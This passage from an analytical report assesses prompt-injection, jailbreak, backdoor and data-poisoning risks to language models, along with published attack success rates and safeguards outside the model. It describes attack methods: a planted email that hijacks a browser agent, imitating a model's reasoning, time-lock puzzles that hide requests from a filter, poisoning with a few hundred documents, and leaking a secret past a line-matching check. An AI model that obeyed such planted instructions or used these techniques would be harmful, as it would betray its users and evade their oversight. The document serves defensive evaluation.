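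OpenAI keeps retraining its models as it discovers new attacks. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI built an attacking model that learns by trial and error. It found an attack in which a planted email caused the browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI then trained the agent against the newly found class of attacks. This process can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but the need to keep repeating it suggests that OpenAI has not fixed the underlying weakness.

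### Designs that mark data separately

Another approach is to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. A standard model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "delete" starts with the same embedding in a developer's command as in a stranger's CV. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this by rotating the embeddings of data, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). Software outside the model decides which tokens are data, so an attacker cannot relabel them through clever wording.

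This lowered the average attack success rate across several models from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another, even though Zverev and colleagues did not train the models on any attacks. That is a real improvement, but it gives models much weaker protection than parameterised queries gave databases.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) went further by changing attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step. A model has many attention heads, each of which divides its attention among the earlier tokens. The new design gives each head a learned "gate" between 0 and 1 for untrusted text, and multiplies that text's weights by the gate before scaling all the weights to add up to 1. If a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the user's request and a planted instruction, a gate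 of 0.01 shifts about 99% of it to the request. Other heads can keep their gates near 1, so the model can still use the information in the untrusted text.

Gates reduced the success rate of the strongest attack that did not require access to the model's weights from 97% to 10% on the openly available model GPT-OSS-20B, and from 99% to 1% on Llama 3.3 70B. But attackers with full access to the weights could still reach a 50% success rate by using about three times as much computing power. A stronger boundary can also make a model less useful. Shilov and colleagues found that ASIDE completed only 10% of tasks on a standard agent benchmark because it struggled to use tools.

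*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) likewise attaches labels to text, and outsiders cannot change them. In its tests on a model with 8 billion weights, this cut the success of two attacks by more than a factor of ten, even though the attackers knew the weights. An attacker cannot forge the label, but the model's response to labelled text is learned and can still be wrong.

These experiments weaken David C's argument. His description of a single, undivided stream fits standard models, but researchers can build models that treat data differently starting at the first layer. Nobody has yet shown that such a design stops every attack.

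Even if a model perfectly separated instructions from data, false data could still mislead it. When a model scores CVs, their contents have to affect the score, so a candidate can raise it by lying. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people play on each other, such as a plausible email about a company restructuring. Detecting them can be as hard as detecting a lie, and the system often lacks the context to judge. This difficulty comes from the task, so redesigning the model will not remove it.

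### Why people's gullibility is only a partial answer

Hospitals and banks trust people with high-risk work even though people can be deceived. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer's software caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends giving an AI agent the same limits a person would have in a similar situation.

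The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses while prompt injection exploits the model's architecture. This objection is weak on its own, since a wrong prescription harms a patient whichever kind of weakness caused it. Schneier on Security gives a better reason to doubt the comparison, which is that people sense when a request is odd, stop, and ask a manager, whereas today's models are far more easily fooled.

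However, people do not always spot danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers using its programming agent. According to Willison, the researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the study measured attention to routine requests, not resistance to a skilled fraudster. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer is safer.

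Scale is a more serious difference between people and models. A fraudster who fools one bank clerk must start again with the next, but an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, and the attacker can rehearse it in private. Attacks can also carry over to models made by other companies. Shilov and colleagues trained an attacking model against two OpenAI models and then tried it on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, where it succeeded 76% of the time. The comparison with people therefore shows that a technology can be fit for high-risk work even if it can be deceived, but it does not show that current models are as dependable as trained staff.

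### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several theorems support the claim that some weaknesses are permanent, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real product.

The proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* starts with the security requirement that a model's decisions to refuse, use a tool or save something to memory should not change when an outsider rewrites a text without changing its meaning. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal states and guesses which kind of text it came from has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), the lowest possible. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of states and 1 if their states never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the observer is wrong 5% of the time.

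Some overlap is certain in the initial embeddings, because a word such as "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. But the proof assumes an overlap in later states, which also reflect the surrounding text. The experiments by Ye and colleagues make this assumption reasonable for current models, though a new design could make it false. The theorem also doesn't cover systems in which separate software authorises every action.

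Wolf and colleagues studied jailbreaks in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). In their mathematical framework, for any behaviour that the model might produce, there is a prompt that can trigger it, and longer prompts do so more reliably.

In a simplified example, a model is a mixture of a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one, with odds of a million to one in favour of the first. If each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to come from the badly behaved model as from the well-behaved one, each sentence doubles the odds in the badly behaved model's favour. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, because doubling 20 times multiplies them by just over a million. Safety training that makes the bad behaviour rarer forces an attacker to write a longer prompt but does not rule the attack out. The example assumes that the attacker can write enough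 suitable sentences and that no other safeguard intervenes.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that check prompts before they reach the model. Its proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a certain amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not, so the filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

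The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter runs much faster than the model. The second assumption is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would need safeguards of its own. However, the proof shows only that some models exist that no such filter can protect, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses. In 2016 attackers used a seemingly theoretical flaw in smart contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, to steal more than $60 million.

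Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, but it matters only where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Patient numbers in an email are much easier to detect. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside the model cannot make it safe, is compatible with David C's advice to put safeguards outside the model. He mainly recommends limits on what the system can do, and those work without recognising a harmful prompt.

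*The Defense Trilemma*, whose theorems a computer has checked, also proves a version of its result for a finite set of prompts. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must map at least two different prompts to the same one, and so lose information. This loss is modest, since refusing harmful requests also means treating many different prompts the same way.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that a dishonest developer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor that activates only for inputs with a valid signature. A customer who doesn't know the secret key has practically no chance of finding the backdoor by testing. For some training methods, even an expert who examines the weights and training data cannot detect a backdoor. Both results assume that standard cryptography is secure, and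 the second covers only particular algorithms. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model should still take the results seriously, because testing cannot prove that the supplier left no backdoor.

None of these worst-case theorems predicts how often attacks will succeed in practice. A dangerous prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it with reasonable effort. Willison describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an AI assistant. The theorems are consistent with that result and would have been consistent with 6,000 successes. They do give buyers a reason to reject a vendor's promise that a product of the kind they cover will stop every attack.

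### Poisoning

An attacker who can only publish web pages has less power than a dishonest developer. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

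The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that they could measure without further training.

The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. That model was no better protected than the smallest, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

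This does not show that 250 web pages could turn a commercial product against its users. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

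In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for three small models to plant a harmful behaviour. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. Given 32 tries at each test prompt, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Tests of the models' general abilities showed no sign of the backdoor.

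The backdoor therefore survived clean post-training, but the poisoned share was about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as many as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a poisoned share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model.

Larger models are not always more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used posts in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Post-training may correct a general preference more easily than a behaviour that appears only when triggered.

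The effect of poisoning also depends on more than the number of poisoned documents. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced none of the planted behaviour, while fine-tuning on 2,500 mixed with 97,500 clean examples produced it 92% of the time in one run. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) shows that a model's sensitivity to poisoning also depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. Souly and colleagues' finding that poisoning requires a near-constant number of documents therefore applies to the conditions they tested and is not a general law.

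Any model that learns from examples can learn from bad ones, but an attacker must first get them into the training data. A company can control who contributes data when it trains a tumour-detection program on scans from hospitals it knows. A developer that collects billions of web pages cannot check them all by hand, though it can inspect the data and the finished model after an attack. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), some methods can recover hidden triggers just by running the model, but triggers that vary or depend on general features of the input remain hard to detect.

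### Inherent limits and unsolved problems

On present evidence, prompt injection is an inherent limit of standard language models that process text from outsiders. Researchers have found a cause in how these models represent text and linked it to successful attacks. Training has reduced the problem but not removed it. A different design may remove the weakness, if attention gates or protected labels withstand determined attackers in larger models.

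Two other weaknesses are inherent in a narrower sense. Any system that judges what strangers write can be misled by a convincing lie, whatever its design. Where the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues applies, a buyer cannot rule out a backdoor by testing the model.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues suggests that training alone will not eliminate them, but it does not establish how rare or difficult to carry out they could become.

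Poisoning through web data is an unsolved problem, but better control of the data or better detection could still stop it. Adversarial examples are probably also an unsolved problem rather than a permanent limit. *The Defense Trilemma* cites defences that have mathematical guarantees for particular models, as well as work suggesting that making models more robust may reduce their accuracy.

The second premise therefore holds for a standard language model that reads job applications or referral letters, because nobody can yet remove prompt injection from the model itself. It does not hold for every AI model in a high-risk use, since the credit-scoring model accepts no free text.

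## How often attacks on current models succeed

Published success rates for prompt injection on current models range from 0% to more than 90%. Both extremes come from tests of one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those tests differed in the task, the safeguards and the attacker, so a success rate is useful only with a description of the test.

### Three ways to count successes

Testers calculate attack success rates in different ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario is one task with one place for the attacker's text, such as summarising an inbox that contains a hostile email. The rate after k attempts is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k tries.

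The same experiment can produce very different success rates depending on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which the model controlled a web browser and attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the scenarios, or 8.5%. Giving attackers more attempts can only raise the rate per scenario, so that rate means little unless the testers also state the number of attempts.

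The right measure of attack success depends on the use. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV usually gets one try with each employer, so the success rate per attempt is the closest measure of the threat, though it can understate the threat from an applicant who has rehearsed on another copy of the product. Someone who wants to hijack a power company's agent can send it a new email every day, so the success rate after many attempts is a better guide.

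### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, an attacker fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even if p is only 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In practice, attack attempts are not independent. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on computer use, in which an agent reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. The attacker was Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that learns to write better attacks. When the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons before answering, and had no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed,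 but Anthropic measured a success rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts. With additional safeguards, the rates were 9.7% for one attempt and 57.1% after 200.

The formula fails here because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's computer-use test has 14 scenarios, and 78.6% corresponds to 11 of them. Attackers must have found some of those 11 easy, given the high success rate on the first attempt, while all 200 attempts failed in the other three. Suppose attackers succeed half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. They will break only 10% of the scenarios, however many attempts they make. But their average success rate is 5% per attempt, from which the formula predicts almost certain success after 200 attempts.

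Results for an older model follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. From the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

An attacker who learns from each failure may be more likely to succeed on the next attempt, so the formula can also underestimate the danger in a particular scenario. Testers who want to know what a persistent attacker could achieve have to measure it, because they cannot calculate it from the result of a single attempt.

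### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger competition, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3.3% of the time. Those models are now old. Gray Swan turned attacks that had worked on several models into a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for new models. Anthropic stopped using it within about a year because recent Claude models resisted nearly all of its attacks.

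*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 13 models and 464 participants. Gray Swan ran it with support from AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It covered 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote software or operated a computer. In one, a user asked which emails were urgent, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

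Participants wrote text for one place an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a comment in a code file. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took that action and gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

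These percentages depend on which attempts are counted. Participants could try out an attack before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, submitted or not, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its reply met the other criteria in only about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. Concealment matters much more when a person could still reverse the action. But if an agent has already sent a patient's records to a stranger, the breach has happened whether or not the agent reports it, so 16% is the more relevant figure in such cases.

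The gap between the best and worst models also depends on the measure. Attackers succeeded 17 times as often per attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5, which resisted 99.5% of attempts. The gap was less than threefold when measured by scenario, since attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the final results and against Opus in 13 of them (35%).

The number of successful attacks on every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants kept finding attacks that worked, even against the most robust models. These successes could have come repeatedly from the same few scenarios, so they do not show that attacks would eventually have succeeded in every scenario.

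Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks across the models. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an openly available model from Alibaba, but only 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses therefore has reason to develop attacks on the most robust one available. One attack template, with only minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

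The most successful strategy was to imitate the model's own reasoning. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify the source of a passage mostly by how it sounds. The strategy's advantage was small, however, and it succeeded in 4.3% of attempts. Most of the models had their thinking mode switched off, which may have affected how well the strategy worked.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of advanced scientific knowledge and found a weak correlation of −0.31, which could easily have arisen by chance with so few models. Robustness depended more on which company had trained the model.

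An expert attacker with the same information as the participants could succeed considerably more often than the average rates Dziemian and colleagues report. The participants varied in skill, and a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the averages include many clumsy attempts. Dziemian and colleagues therefore go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, even though real attackers rarely know so much about their target.

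### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Benchmarks replay existing attacks, often written for a different model, so they cannot show how attackers would adapt to a new defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found defences that held fixed attacks to a success rate of about 1% but failed more than 95% of the time against adaptive attacks tailored to each one. The 1% was correct for the attacks in the original tests, but it was almost no guide to what a determined attacker could do. Anthropic cites this work in its system cards and warns that fixed sets of attacks can provide "a false sense of security".

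In Anthropic's computer-use test, the attacker Shade initially had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of Shade, which succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of first attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

A larger reversal followed in September 2026, when Anthropic published new results for Opus 5 on programming tasks. The existing version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. A new version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic's probes, which scan the material an agent reads for planted instructions, cut the new version's success rate to 18.21%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

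Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and gave it 200 tries at each. A criminal would not normally know the details of a company's system, and repeated failures might raise an alarm. These are good reasons to expect a lower rate in practice. But Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and did not adjust it for Opus 5, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might succeed more often than Shade did.

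Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks, "in over 99% of cases", the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This is a good result against one known technique, but it doesn't show how well the filter would stop a new technique designed to get past it.

### Results for recent Claude models

The September results cover Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model from Anthropic's most capable generally available line. Both models used thinking in all the tests below. The programming test used only the probes as safeguards, while the browser test added a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

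| Test | Measure | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Within 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Computer use, no probes | Per attempt | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Browser, no safeguards | Per attempt | 2.09% | 2.64% |
| Browser, with safeguards | Per attempt | 0% | 0% |
| Programming, older attacker, no probes | Per attempt | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Programming, newer attacker, no probes | Per attempt | 90.93% | 56.87% |
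| Programming, newer attacker, with probes | Per attempt | 18.21% | 12.80% |

Neither Fable 5.1 nor Opus 5 is more robust in every test. Fable 5.1 did better on the benchmark and against the newer programming attacker, but worse against the older one. Attacks succeeded twice in 2,800 computer-use attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, which is too few to show which model is more robust.

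Many of these figures are for a combination of models. When Anthropic's filters detect a request that might involve hacking, they can send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer. In the test with the newer programming attacker, about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and not on any of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A filter meant to prevent misuse by users had therefore made the product more vulnerable to attacks by outsiders. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

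This also shows why testers need to examine the whole system. Someone who tested only Fable 5.1 would have concluded that it resisted the attacks, even though the product's users would have been exposed to them more than half the time with the probes off.

Anthropic's July system card reports results for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the same browser scenarios. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 3.70% on Opus 5, both with thinking. With safeguards, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 and none succeeded on Opus 5. Newer and more capable models did not always resist attacks better. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% on the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.

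Comparisons across different versions of a test can mislead. In February, Anthropic reported that browser attacks on Opus 4.6, without safeguards and with extended thinking, succeeded in 0.29% of attempts. It then replaced the test's 389 scenarios with 129 others, which used attacks from professional testers, before reporting a rate about a hundred times higher for Opus 4.8. Because the test changed, the higher rate doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was a hundred times more vulnerable.

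The Gray Swan benchmark changed too. In July, attackers had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the chance had risen to 4.8%. The later test also allowed requests to pass to an older model, but Anthropic found that this made little difference to Fable 5.1's benchmark results, so the new attacks are the likelier explanation for the increase.

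Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model's system card has its own section on prompt injection, so the September figures should not be taken as results for Fable 5.2.

### Comparing developers

Models from other companies did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the July version, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two GPT-5.6 models. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate against Opus 5 even with 15 attempts. In September, the best result among other companies' models was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most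 of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic published these comparisons and has an interest in the results, but Gray Swan chose the attacks and built the September benchmark with government institutes and several developers. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. If so, Claude's lead is larger than the comparisons show.

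Gray Swan collects its attacks through competitions, and models targeted in them tend to do worse on the benchmark because people wrote some of the attacks specifically for those models. Anthropic warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable for this reason, and in September it left out all models that had been targets. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant that all the attacks had been written for other models. The results are therefore a better guide to which model resists such attacks than to which would resist an attacker who targets it specifically.

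Buyers have few other figures to go on. In an article about the Opus 4.6 system card, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer that publishes attack success rates broken down by setting, number of attempts and set of safeguards. OpenAI has described how it attacks and retrains its own browser agent, but a description of the process doesn't give buyers a success rate they can compare.

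The most detailed results for openly available models come from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. When they reran successful attacks, the attacks worked 30% of the time on Moonshot's Kimi K2 with thinking, 35% on Kimi K2 without it, and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. A hospital that wants to run an open model on its own computers would have to test the current version itself or pay someone to do it.

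### What zero successes can establish

If none of n independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on, so the upper limit on its failure rate, 3/n, is 2.3%. The result is compatible with a product that attackers could break in one scenario out of 43, given ten tries in each. Here n counts scenarios rather than attempts, because ten attempts in the same scenario are not independent. If a scenario is hard to attack, all ten are likely to fail. Using all 1,290 attempts would wrongly lower the limit to 0.23%.

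Showing that attacks succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 independent trials without a success. No test in Anthropic's system cards comes close to that many separate scenarios. Automated testing could produce many more trials, but thousands of slight variations on one email would provide much less evidence than the same number of different tasks and attacks.

The formula also requires the trials to be a random sample of the attacks that matter, which is the harder condition to meet. Attackers do not choose methods at random, and they reuse those that work. If a test contains only old attacks, running more of them gives a more precise estimate of how well the system resists old attacks but no information about new ones.

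Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without once obeying the attacker. If these were independent trials, they would put the attack success rate below about 0.1%. But the requests came from only 40 scenarios, and they excluded those that Anthropic's filters had passed to an older model. The excluded requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks, and the test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

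### The claim that browser attacks are nearly solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its suggestion on a test in which attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. It contrasted this result with OpenAI's December 2025 view that the problem may never be fully solved. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because OpenAI was discussing whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection altogether, while the test measured how often a particular set of attacks worked on one company's product.

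Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about an eighth as often as attacks on Opus 4.8 in the same scenarios, a difference far too large to be chance. Other companies have made progress too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Opus 5's zero, however, is mostly due to the safeguards. When Anthropic switched them off, attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios, so the model still has the weakness. With safeguards on, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded only once in 1,290 attempts, so the drop from one to zero is no evidence of further improvement. The success rate against Mythos 5 fell from 29.7% without safeguards to zero with them, which suggests that the same safeguards can protect even a very vulnerable model against these attacks. The result is therefore much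 stronger evidence that controls outside the model work than that a developer has fixed the model itself.

It is less clear how well the safeguards would work against attackers who had studied them. For the September browser test, Anthropic generated the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones. The newer models therefore faced a fixed set of attacks, though a high-quality one. With safeguards on, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 again had no failures, this time in 110 scenarios, but one attack succeeded against Fable 5 after a filter passed the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks in this test and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

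Earlier results near zero are a reason for caution, because they rose sharply when Gray Swan improved the attacker, Shade. Shade's success rate against Opus 4.5 on computer use went from 0% to 78.6%, and its success rate against Opus 5 on programming went from under 3% to over 90%. Browser attacks may turn out differently because an attacker has to get past two layers of protection from Anthropic, but a test in which the attacker wasn't trying to defeat those layers can't show whether they will.

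Even a complete defence for browser agents would not show that other uses are secure. In September, probes still let through 18.21% of the newer programming attacks on Opus 5. A program that reads referral letters or ranks CVs differs from both browser and programming agents, and it may not have Anthropic's safeguards. Attacks on it could succeed more or less often than any of the published rates. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe included tools for healthcare and finance, but its overall attack success rate for tool use, 4.82%, also covers shopping, home automation and software development.

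Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results that make its models look bad, including the 90.93%. But it still decides which tests to run and when to replace them, and a test its models already pass is of little use. Inviting outsiders to attack the current product would give stronger evidence. Anthropic had previously reported results from a bug bounty, a live competition in which participants directly attacked its latest model. When it released Opus 5 in July, attacks had succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, but the company was still setting up the bug bounty for that model.

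## Controls outside the model

Anthropic's browser tests suggest that safeguards can protect a product even when its model is easy to hijack. A compensating control is a safeguard outside the model that makes a successful attack less likely or less harmful. Hospitals already use such controls for other equipment. If a manufacturer stops supplying security patches for an old scanner, the hospital can keep using it but disconnect it from the internet, so that far fewer people can reach the vulnerable software.

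AI providers can take the same approach, because the AI Act and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre apply the security duty to the whole system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) argues that careful design may keep a system secure against prompt injection even if its model is vulnerable. The third premise of the case against deployment is that, for some systems, nobody has proved that any such control works. Whether that is true depends on the kind of control and how much useful work it prevents.

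### Controls that judge and controls that do not

Some controls use a second model to check for danger, such as a detector that searches incoming text for planted instructions or a filter that examines each action the agent proposes. These controls can help a great deal. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic described even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

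Detectors also vary widely. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a test on newly generated attacks, 17.5% of which succeeded against an undefended agent. Two detectors each reduced this to 7.5%, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with one and only 40% with the other. A third defence, MELON, did not help. Attackers can also adapt to a filter, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of known phrases.

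Deterministic controls apply the same rule whatever the model outputs. Permissions determine which files and tools an agent can use. Isolation confines the agent to a "sandbox", a closed environment that may have no internet access. In a fixed workflow, conventional software carries out the steps in a set order and calls the model for only some of them. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that these controls don't need to recognise an attack but need a clear specification of what the agent should be doing.

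A deterministic control can still enforce the wrong rule. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave a programming agent tasks such as uploading a status report to an approved service, along with planted instructions to send a secret. A sandbox without a network connection stopped every attack but also blocked the legitimate uploads, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another.

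Singh and Srinivasa then let a program outside the sandbox deliver any request addressed to the approved service. This restored the uploads but also let the secret be stolen again, because the program checked only the address, not the contents. They next blocked any message containing a complete line from the secret file. Two attacks got around this by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. The experiments were small and used a single model, but one counterexample is enough to show that a message to an approved destination can still be unsafe.

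Ordinary permissions also don't account for what an agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is permitted to read a database and send emails. Each action is harmless alone, but together they are enough for an attacker to leak the database. A better control would determine what the agent may do next based on what it has already read.

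### Matching privileges to the author of the text

David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever sent the text it is processing. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A hospital's AI assistant reading a referral letter could then do only what the sender could do, such as request an appointment, and could not open other patients' records.

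The rule works only if the hospital knows who wrote the text. A family doctor's letter may include a paragraph pasted from a patient's email, and a forger can copy a letterhead. The hospital should therefore apply the privileges of the least trusted person who could have written any part of the letter. The restriction must last as long as the letter stays in the model's prompt, because a planted instruction might take effect several steps later.

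Applying the rule strictly makes the assistant much less useful. For example, it needs access to the patient's existing prescriptions to compare a letter with them, and the letter's sender may not have that access. More elaborate designs recover some of this usefulness by separating the model that reads from the model that acts.

### Six design patterns

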